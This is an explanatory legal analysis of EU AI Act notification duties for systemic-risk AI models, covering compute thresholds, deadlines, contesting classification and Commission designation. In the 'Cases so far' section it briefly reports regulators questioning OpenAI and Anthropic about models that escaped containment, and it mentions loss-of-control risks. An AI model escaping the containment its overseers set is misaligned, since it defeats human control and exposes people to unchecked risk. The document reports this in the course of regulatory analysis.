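Large training runs need chips, electricity and money that a company has to reserve months ahead. Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that because planning includes "the upfront allocation of compute resources", providers are able to know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Under the guidelines, if the estimate that providers make before the large pre-training run meets the threshold, the Commission expects a notification within two weeks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says providers must notify "when developing" a model with systemic risk.

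The guidelines also lower the degree of certainty needed to trigger notification. Under the Act, the duty to notify can arise when it "becomes known" that a model will meet the requirement. The Commission says that a notification may be due once the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet it. A provider that thinks a run is 70% likely to go ahead at full size does not know that it will, so only the Commission's wording would call for a notification.

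If the first estimate is below the threshold, the provider has nothing to file but must keep tracking compute. The guidelines call for close monitoring of both actual and expected compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life. The provider therefore has to count planned stages as well as completed runs, because a plan can start the two-week notification period well before the model's compute crosses the threshold. In practice, someone at the company needs to keep a running total for each model, and the teams that do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data have to tell that person how much compute they plan to use before they start.

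### A run planned at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer plans to train a model for the EU market on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation for 42 days, which comes to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training stages would only add to this total, so they don't affect whether the developer has to notify the Commission. The dates below are invented.

| Date | Event | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Engineers finish the estimate of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 January |
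| 1 February 2027 | Management approves the run and reserves the chips | 15 February |
| 1 March 2027 | Pre-training starts | 15 March |
| 19 March 2027 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | 2 April |
| 12 April 2027 | Pre-training ends | |

Under the guidelines the clock starts on 11 January, and the notification is due by 25 January, five weeks before training begins.

The developer could argue for 1 February. Engineers often prepare estimates for several possible runs, and until management picks one, nobody knows that this model will exist. The recital supports this argument because it connects a provider's knowledge with the allocation of compute, which took place on 1 February. One could reply that crossing the threshold is already reasonably likely once the company has an estimate for a run it seriously intends. The strength of each argument would depend on the company's records. A figure in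 a budget request is stronger evidence of serious intent than a figure in a comparison of four options.

The later dates are much harder to defend. If the word "or" in Article 52(1) allowed a developer to wait until the model actually meets the threshold on 19 March, the phrase about a requirement that "will be met" would have no effect. The recital also explains why providers know in advance that a model will meet the threshold.

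Notifying in January does not by itself bring the other systemic-risk duties forward, because the guidelines classify a model from the moment it meets the condition, which on a strict reading is 19 March. Filing early therefore adds little burden for the developer. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification if the developer later cancels the run, but it would be sensible to tell the AI Office.

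### A run that later training carries over the threshold

A second developer plans a smaller model, with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 0.5 × 10^24 of fine-tuning. The model sells well, and the developer decides to improve it with a long round of reinforcement learning.

| Date | Event | Cumulative compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | First estimate, before pre-training | 8.0 × 10^24 expected |
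| 1 June 2027 | Release in the EU | 8.2 × 10^24 actual |
| 6 September 2027 | Researchers propose reinforcement learning costing 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.07 × 10^25 expected |
| 20 September 2027 | Management approves the proposal | 1.07 × 10^25 expected |
| 4 October 2027 | Reinforcement learning starts | 8.2 × 10^24 actual |
| 9 November 2027 | The model passes the threshold | 1.0 × 10^25 actual |
| 23 November 2027 | Reinforcement learning ends | 1.07 × 10^25 actual |

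No notification is due in February. The notification period is best counted from 20 September, when the developer commits to training that will take the model over the compute threshold, so it should file by 4 October. A developer that instead waits for the logs to show the crossing would file by 23 November, the last day of training.

The Commission could argue for 6 September if such proposals are nearly always approved. It could even argue for February, because a company that has given each of its earlier models a large round of reinforcement learning could reasonably have foreseen another. An estimate that leaves out that round reflects the approved budget rather than the compute the model was likely to use. The developer could argue that compute spent after the first release does not count, as one reading of recital 111 suggests. The total would then stay at 8.2 × 10^24 and no notification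 would ever be due. However, the Commission counts training over the model's whole life, so a developer that relies on this reading should expect a dispute.

Frequent small updates make the date harder to find because no single decision looks important. Suppose the developer adds 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP every month. The sixth update takes the total to exactly 10^25, and the seventh takes it over, since the presumption applies only above the threshold. But a developer with a standing schedule of monthly updates can predict the seventh, so its two weeks to notify probably start when that update becomes likely, which may be several months before it happens.

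### What to file

Article 52(1) asks for "the information necessary to demonstrate that the relevant requirement has been met". For a notification based on compute, the guidelines name two items in particular:

- the estimated amount of compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and with two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP;
- a description of the method, including any approximations the provider used where it lacked precise information.

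For the first developer, the second item could be a paragraph giving the number and type of chips, the planned number of days, the peak speed, the expected utilisation and the reason for expecting it, and which later stages the compute figure includes. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so if the developer reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere between about 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25.

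Rounding can also mislead near the threshold. An estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25 at two significant figures, which appears not to exceed the threshold. The duty to notify depends on the unrounded estimate, which belongs in the description of the method.

A notification can be short unless the provider argues that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The provider can send these arguments with the notification, but they require much more evidence about the model's capabilities.

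### How to file

Providers must submit the notification through EU SEND, a platform that the European Commission says protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of submissions. It also accepts serious-incident reports, requests to reassess a designation, the safety documents that signatories of the code must submit, and reports from providers that comply without signing the code. The Commission's page cites Articles 51(2) and 52(2) for notifications, although the duty itself is in Article 52(1). The page also has downloadable technical guidance on submitting documents.

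The same passage mentions an "Explanatory Notice". This appears to be the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which concerns the summary of training data that every provider must publish. If so, it will not help providers fill in a notification.

The process was simpler in August 2025, when the European Commission told providers to email an AI Office mailbox and said practical guidance on notifications was available. Its overview of the obligations still lists a mailbox for providers who need to notify and offers the guidance, though the address has one fewer hyphen. Providers can use the mailbox to request the guidance, but EU SEND is now mandatory for submitting the documents, so relying on email alone risks missing the two-week deadline.

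### Providers outside the EU

Article 52(1) requires the provider to notify the Commission, wherever the provider is based. The Commission accepts notifications from an authorised representative "where applicable", so an American or Chinese developer can submit the notification itself or have its EU representative do so. If the representative files late, the provider is still in breach, because Article 52 places the duty only on the provider.

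A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative before it places the model on the market, but it must usually notify the Commission before training, perhaps a year earlier. A company new to Europe may have no representative by then and would have to file the notification itself, unless it appoints one early. By August 2026 the AI Office expected providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk and appointed a representative, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026). Mätzler is a lawyer who represents model providers, so he sees their correspondence but also has a commercial interest in the appointment of representatives.

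If a developer has excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider under the guidelines. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the company presumably has to notify the Commission and estimate the compute for a training run it did not carry out. It can multiply the model's parameter and token counts if the developer has released them. Its two-week notification period can hardly start before it decides to launch the product in the EU, though neither the Act nor the guidelines covers this.

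### When a new version needs a fresh notification

The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as one model, so one notification should cover all its versions and updates. A model from a new run needs its own notification if it exceeds the threshold.

The guidelines' broad reading of "model" implies that updates need no new notification, though the guidelines do not state this explicitly. They also have no rule on correcting a reported compute figure. A provider that reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP in January and reaches 4.0 × 10^25 by the end of the year still has the same model in the same class, and nothing in Article 52 obliges it to notify again. It must keep its technical documentation up to date, and the AI Office can request that documentation. Sending the new figure anyway would be prudent when the difference far exceeds the 30% margin.

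A second filing is clearly necessary in two situations. First, if the Commission has accepted a provider's arguments and removed a model from the systemic-risk class, its decision will require the provider to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially or prove incomplete or wrong. Second, if another company modifies a model with systemic risk so heavily that it becomes a provider, it must notify the Commission of the modified model, regardless of what the original developer has filed. The guidelines call for the same information from that company, a compute estimate and a method.

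A company that distils a small model from its own large one usually does not need to notify the Commission again. The small model either counts as part of the large one and is covered by its notification, or counts as a separate model and falls below the threshold.

### Models in training on 2 August 2025

The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025, when several companies presumably had large training runs finished, in progress or planned. The guidelines gave them only the ordinary two weeks. A provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a model with systemic risk, for release after that date, was expected to notify by 16 August 2025. The two weeks ran from 2 August rather than from the provider's compute estimate, which might have been months old.

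The Commission was more lenient about everything else. It invited providers that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply, and promised particular consideration to companies that had never placed a model with systemic risk on the EU market.

For models on the market before 2 August 2025, the later deadline of 2 August 2027 applies even if an update takes them over the threshold in the meantime. It is unclear whether the provider must notify the Commission by that date or has two more weeks, as providers did in 2025. Article 111(3) requires providers to take the steps needed "to comply" by that date, so filing before then is safer.

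### How providers miss the deadline

Late discovery is the most likely failure in a large company. One team may generate private synthetic data while another merges two sets of weights, and nobody adds up the compute until the technical documentation is due. Under the first limb of Article 52(1), time runs from the moment the model meets the requirement, whether or not anyone has noticed. A provider that finds in July that its model crossed the threshold in March is already months late. It should file at once and explain how the mistake happened. Records of honest monitoring would help it more than an argument about when it "knew".

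A provider can undercount compute because it misreads the rules or because its data are poor. For example, a provider that counts only parameter updates may place a model below the threshold when the compute used to generate private synthetic data would take it over. The 30% margin probably does not excuse this, because it allows for uncertainty in measurement and the provider has left out a whole category that the Commission's annex includes. A provider has a better case for leaving out items the annex does not mention, such as the attempts in reinforcement learning, if it recorded its interpretation at the time.

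An unreleased model is not exempt from notification if its provider intends to place it on the EU market, the condition used in both the Commission's guidelines and the *General FAQ*. Some providers may believe that they don't have to notify until release, because the Act's definitions of a provider and of a general-purpose AI model both refer to placing on the market. But that reading would make no sense of the early deadline, which can fall while a model is still in training or before training starts.

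It is harder to determine whether the Act covers a model that a company truly intends to keep in-house. The Commission's position is that the exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, which would bring such a model under the Act, but a court might disagree. A company might also train a model for research alone and decide a year later to sell it. Although the model met the threshold long before, the best reading is that the two weeks start when the company decides to release it. The company would benefit from keeping a record of when it made that decision. The Act's reach before release also matters for enforcement. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release, though how far the Act covers testing at that stage is in dispute.

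### What happens if a provider does not notify

Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk if it learns of the model without being notified. It may also fine the provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A notification overdue since August 2025 was still due throughout the first year, even though the Commission could not yet impose fines. According to the guidelines, from 2 August 2026 the Commission will enforce all duties against providers that are not fully compliant on that date.

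If a provider fails to notify, the guidelines still apply the duties for models with systemic risk from the moment the model met the condition, not from the date of designation. Suppose the second developer above never files, and the Commission designates its model on 1 March 2028. The developer should have been evaluating the model, mitigating its risks and reporting incidents since 9 November 2027. It may have broken Article 55 for almost four months, in addition to Article 52. For a company that has done none of this work, the breach of Article 55 could matter more than the failure to notify.

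The Commission depends heavily on providers' own figures, but it has other sources of information. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a qualified alert about a model, and downstream providers can lodge complaints. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool. This may be the most useful of the three for this purpose, since a company's engineers usually know how much compute a training run used.

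### How many models, and which

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date. It sets no date for the first version and protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. By early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect, neither a published list nor an official count of notifications could be found. A list may exist somewhere less visible or be in preparation.

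The nearest official figure dates from early 2025, when the European Commission said that "a handful of companies" were developing such models. That figure predates the notification requirement, counts companies rather than models, and is now out of date. When the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, it put additional questions to the providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports, so it must have known or assumed which providers those were. It has been reluctant to share such details. In September 2026 the Commission would not even comment on which model versions are available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

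Early notification may be part of the difficulty, because a complete and current list could reveal that a company is about to train a large model, which is the kind of secret that Article 52(6) protects. That would be a reason to leave out unreleased models, but it is a weak reason for having no list of models already on sale in Europe.

This gap affects companies that modify other people's models. If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, a fallback limit determines whether it becomes a provider. That limit differs by a factor of a hundred depending on whether the original is a model with systemic risk. Without a list of such models, the company may be unable to tell which limit applies. For now, the only dependable way to find out is to ask the original provider.

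## Contesting the classification, and designation by the Commission

The 10^25 FLOP threshold creates only a presumption, which can be wrong. A mediocre model may have been trained with a great deal of compute, and an excellent one with much less. Article 52 lets the provider of a model above the threshold argue that it does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

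### What a provider can argue

Under Article 52(2), a provider may send "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification to show that, because of its specific characteristics, its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. The European Commission distinguishes two lines of argument in its guidelines.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. By definition, a model without them cannot present systemic risks. Read literally, Article 52(2) does not quite fit this argument, because it refers to a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities. The Commission nevertheless lets the provider contest the presumption that the model has these capabilities.

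A provider can also concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still presents no systemic risks. The guidelines give no example of a successful argument of this kind, and they rule out the most obvious one, which is that the provider has safeguards or plans to add them. The European Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating. This position makes practical sense, because if a filter against dangerous requests took a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have a duty under Article 55 to test the filter or keep it working. The provider can instead count its safeguards towards the mitigation that Article 55 requires.

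### Evidence and the burden of proof

The provider has to produce the evidence. According to the European Commission, the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a provider that raises only some doubt will probably lose.

The evidence should include whatever the provider knows at the time about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. Because notification usually comes before training, these results may be forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis, in which a developer trains smaller models and extrapolates from their scores. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

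- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples;
- how they select and process the data, and which training techniques they use;
- the types of input and output, the expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once) and the expected use of tools.

These details help the Commission judge how much to trust a forecast. For example, a model's score without tools may be a poor guide to what it can do with a web browser and a program for running code.

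The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It has published no scale for this, but a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of contesting the classification successfully than one trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP that has the same expected scores.

### A large but weak model

Suppose a developer plans to train a dense model with 150 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, for use in the EU's 24 official languages. Training it takes 6 × 150 billion × 14 trillion = 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Many of the tokens are repeats because little text exists in the smaller languages, and the developer plans no reinforcement learning or tool use. It finishes its compute estimate on 11 January 2027, so it has until 25 January to notify the Commission and attach its arguments.

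The developer has already trained three smaller versions and tested them on a reasoning benchmark. The scores here are invented.

| Training compute, in FLOP | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | 24% |
| 10^23 | 30% |
| 10^24 | 36% |
| 1.26 × 10^25 | 43% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in compute added six percentage points to the score. The full model uses 12.6 times as much compute as the largest test version, so its forecast score is about 43%. The best model on the market scores 88%. Because this gap is so wide and the model's compute is only 26% above the threshold, the developer has a strong case. The Commission could still object that one benchmark is too few, or ask about tasks at which this model might match the best, such as writing in Maltese.

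#### While the argument is pending

Submitting arguments against the classification does not suspend the duties for models with systemic risk. In the European Commission's view, a rejection confirms that the model was in the class all along. If arguments suspended the duties, any provider could gain time by filing weak ones.

In the example, training starts on 1 March and lasts 90 days, so the model passes 10^25 FLOP on 11 May. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments in April, the extra duties presumably never apply. If it accepts them on 1 July, the developer will have had these duties for seven weeks, because acceptance takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer. If it rejects them on 1 July, a developer that had done nothing to comply would have been in breach for seven weeks. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision, so the developer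 should prepare to comply by May even if it expects the Commission to accept its arguments.

#### Rejection and acceptance

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Commission to hear a provider before rejecting its arguments. The Commission sends the provider a draft of its decision, and the provider can respond and see the file, except for other parties' confidential information. The final decision must include reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

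Acceptance frees the provider from the extra duties, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. This duty begins as soon as the provider knows that the change is coming. Suppose the developer decides in 2028 to add reinforcement learning and expects the benchmark score to rise from 43% to 75%. The Commission accepted the original arguments partly because no such training was planned, so the developer should notify the Commission when it makes the decision, without waiting for the new scores. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. It can also designate the model later on other grounds, such as a large number of users.

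### Designation of a model below the threshold

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, the Commission may designate models that providers failed to notify and models whose status nobody had known about. Under Article 52(4), it may also designate a model that never reached the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The duties then apply from when the Commission informs the provider, not retroactively.

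Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must consider. The Act does not weight them, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

The student model from the distillation example shows how they could apply, assuming it counts as a separate model, scores 84% on the benchmark where the best model scores 88%, and can work unattended for hours with a browser and a code editor.

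| Annex XIII criterion | The student model | Supports designation? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | 20 billion | No |
| (b) Quality or size of the data set | 2 trillion tokens from a leading model | Size no, quality yes |
| (c) Training compute, or its cost, time or energy | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| (d) Types of input and output | Text and code | Slightly |
| (e) Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Close to the best model, with tools | Yes |
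| (f) Reach in the EU market | 14,000 registered business users in the EU | Yes |
| (g) Registered end-users | 3 million | Probably |

The provider has no duty to notify the Commission of this model, because the guidelines tie notification to compute. The Commission would have to find the model and justify designating it. Parameters and compute would do little to support designation, since distillation can produce good performance without much of either. The case would rest mainly on criterion (e). The provider might reply that the student has learned to answer the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks and does much worse on unfamiliar work. The Commission could check this by evaluating the model.

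Under criterion (d), the Commission can also consider unusual inputs and outputs. The annex gives biological sequences as an example, so the Commission might examine a model that designs proteins at a scale where it would not examine a chatbot.

#### Can reach alone be enough?

A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This presumption concerns reach, one of seven criteria, and does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk class.

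It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a weak model because many people use it. Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and recital 111 treats significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the Act's definition ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a provider could argue that a model without them cannot pose such a risk, however many people use it. This argument has the advantage of resting on a binding article rather than a non-binding recital. However, the word "impact" in Article 51 would have little purpose if capabilities always decided the matter. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Joint Research Centre, examines the subject but does not necessarily represent the Commission's position.

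Reach is also hard to measure for open models. People who download the parameters and run them on their own computers may never register, so a widely used open model could have few registered users.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve two-year terms. Under Article 90, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. Article 52(4) mentions only the first ground as a basis for designation. This makes little practical difference, because the Commission could still designate a model on its own initiative after an alert on the second ground.

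The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. Members of the panel prepare an alert, which they can do at any time without a request from the AI Office. It must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons.
2. A majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, votes to issue it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that arrives.
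4. The AI Office either closes the alert or, after informing the member states' representatives on the AI Board, uses its powers to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures.

Designation is not among the measures in the last step, so it would need a separate decision under Article 52. The experts may also struggle to gather evidence. To request a provider's internal documents, they need the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse the request. The regulation provides payment only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so members are apparently not paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

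### Asking for a reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation made under Article 52(4) from six months after the decision. If the Commission designated the student model on 1 March 2028, the provider could apply from 1 September. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A claim that the Commission misread the original benchmarks would not qualify, and the provider would presumably have to take that complaint to the EU courts. Under Article 52(5), the Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the designation. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

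### How a model's standing changes over time

The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A model that was among the best in 2025 can therefore fall far behind by 2027, even if its parameters stay the same.

The provider of a designated model could plausibly cite the arrival of much better competitors as a new reason for reassessment. A provider whose model was classified because it met the compute threshold can present arguments with its notification, but Article 52 reserves reassessment for models designated under Article 52(4). The model's training compute never falls, so the presumption continues however outdated the model becomes. The provider could send the AI Office a second notification with new arguments, but nothing in Article 52 obliges the Commission to consider them. The Commission could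 help such providers by raising the threshold.

The date of notification matters for the same reason. The Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", so a developer that notifies in January for a December release has to compare its forecast with January's best models, although stronger ones may be available by December. Providers of older models are in a better position. A company that released a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 and first notifies the Commission in July 2027, shortly before the deadline for such models, can compare it with competitors three years newer.

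A model can also become a candidate for designation without being changed. It may pass 10,000 business users in the EU, or other companies may connect it to more powerful tools. Users may also discover abilities that its developer missed, a possibility noted in recital 111.

### Cases so far

By early December 2026, no contested classification, designation or qualified alert had become public. The scientific panel has had little time to issue an alert. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its enforcement powers began. But the Commission appointed the experts only on 1 June 2026, two months before those powers began (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

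The panel's known work has taken other forms. It contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November 2026, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

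A case could exist without the public knowing. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. The Commission's regulation on the panel requires opinions and recommendations to be published, except for confidential information, but this requirement does not expressly mention alerts. A designation should eventually appear in the list of models with systemic risk, once the Commission publishes that list.

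## How well the compute threshold picks out risky models

The Act treats high training compute as a sign that a model is advanced, and advanced models as likely sources of systemic risk. Either inference can be wrong. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets Article 51 as requiring a model to pose a systemic risk in addition to having high-impact capabilities.

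The compute threshold creates only a presumption, but in practice it matters more than that suggests. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted this because the AI Office has scarce resources and the threshold gives it a concrete cutoff. So far, no model below the threshold has been publicly designated, which fits that prediction.

### The case for compute

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions in the debate. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Limitations as a Regulatory Tool*, Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter that regulators can use to decide which models to examine more closely, but not which safeguards those models need. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker countered that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to fix a threshold in law.

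The main practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, whereas capability tests need a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues for using compute as a trigger because capability tests find only the dangers that testers think to look for.

Compute is also a single number, and two engineers with the same records should calculate roughly the same figure, whereas they could disagree at length about whether a model is among "the most advanced". The cost of large runs keeps most small developers out of the systemic-risk class. The European Commission put the price of a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros, based on a 2024 estimate.

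The compute threshold can pick out risky models only if training compute is related to what models can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has tested this relationship indirectly. It fitted curves to the benchmark scores of language models with known training compute, then used the scores of models left out of the fit to estimate their compute. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to separate most 10^24 FLOP models from 10^25 FLOP models, but not a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP from one at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The comparison included only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so it is weak evidence about models from different generations.

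### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models at or above the threshold and 22 more that are probably below it but that its researchers could not confidently rule out. The list ends around mid-2025, so the current number is almost certainly higher. The researchers looked for models among high scorers on benchmarks and leaderboards, the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, and recent releases by companies with enough hardware. They counted all versions built on one large training run as one model, much as the Commission does.

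Many of the 33 entries are uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of them high-precision, in most cases because the developer had published parameter and token counts or details of its hardware. It labels another 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate, and Epoch AI lists them because of their performance and their developers' resources.

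Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can put a model on the wrong side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The scores of Qwen2.5 72B, a Chinese open model, implied 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, although its training had used 7.9 × 10^24. For DeepSeek-V2, another Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. An unusually efficient model can match the scores of a model trained with more compute, so the method tends to overestimate the compute used by the developers who have improved their algorithms most.

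### When smaller runs reach the same capability

Better algorithms and data let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP to reach at the end of 2023 would take 1.7 × 10^24 a year later and 4.6 × 10^22 at the end of 2026. The last figure is below even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model.

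That extrapolation is a rough guide at best, because estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on which models serve as the baseline. Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok-3 used a lot of compute for what they could do, so measuring from them shows faster progress than measuring from the most efficient models of the same period.

The usual reply to this objection is that developers can also apply better algorithms to their largest runs, so if everyone benefits from the same improvements, the most advanced models should still be those with the most compute. Evidence from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, weakens this reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates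 of their compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which would mean that some of the best models of 2026 used less than a quarter of the compute of a model from the year before.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, lowered his guess for pre-training the Opus 4 series from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to about 7.5 × 10^25, because he now assumes half as many chips and 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic. He also noted that Anthropic's statement does not rule out that its strongest models, Mythos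 and Fable, used more.

Kaplan's upper limit is ten times the EU threshold, so his statement gives no reason to think that these models escape the presumption. It does show that compute is a poor way to rank developers. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure in a US executive order that the government has since revoked, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the presumption.

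How much algorithmic progress matters also depends on whether the law is meant to cover relative or absolute capability. The Act defines capability relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold correctly excludes a small model that matches the best of 2023 but is far behind the best of 2026. But if the 2023 model could help someone build a weapon, so could the small one, and more people could afford to train it. The European Commission partly answers this by saying that the class of models with systemic risk may change over time because society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. However, adaptation takes effort and is not guaranteed to keep pace with a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

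### Distillation and computation during use

Distillation can produce a capable model with a low compute count, because the student model's count excludes the compute used to train its parent. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold because of their size, but it put the full-size o1 and o3 above it.

If one company makes both the parent and the student and sells the parent in Europe, the gap is fairly small, because the company already has to assess the parent's risks and much of that work applies to the student. The threshold is much less useful when a different company trains the student on outputs it bought or collected, or when the parent never reaches the EU market. In those cases, only the Commission can bring the student into the class, by designating it.

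A model can also make up for less training by using more computation on each answer, for example by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 FLOP in one that makes repeated attempts.

The early reasoning models give some reassurance that the threshold catches models that use extra computation when they run. Epoch AI lists o1 and o3 as over the threshold because they were probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o, which was over it. The extra computation during use came on top of a large training run. The mini models, however, suggest that the threshold may miss some capable reasoning models.

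Inference would be hard to add to the count because the amount depends on the user, who may use a thousand times more computation on one question than on another. The provider learns the pattern of use only after release, so a classification that has to come before training cannot easily rely on it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) therefore proposes classifying agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, by how autonomously they operate.

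Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to infer a model's capability from its training compute. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and leading developers' growing focus on reinforcement learning. Compute used for that training counts toward the threshold, but 10^25 FLOP can now produce a more capable model than it could when lawmakers chose the figure.

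### A fixed line and a moving frontier

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) summarises Heim and Koessler's distinction between compute thresholds set above, at and below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier covers only new models whose abilities are hard to predict. One at the frontier may already cover dangerous capabilities. One below it is the most cautious choice but can burden providers unnecessarily. The paper placed 10^25 FLOP at the frontier, although Grok-3, released a month earlier, had used about 46 times as much training compute.

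The threshold now covers a different category of models than it originally did, although no one has amended it. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and a model from the oil company Aramco at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute each. The same presumption applies to them as to Grok-3.

In a 2025 forecast, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grows quickly, with more added each year than the last. The forecast's 90% confidence interval for the total at the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models.

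Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. The researchers first projected the size of each year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time. They then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum much as it has been since 2010.

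| Scenario | Main assumption | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Investment levels off and few developers stay near the frontier | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | Past trends continue, with compute for the largest run growing 4.6 times a year | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | Investment booms and spreads across many developers | About 80 | 528 |

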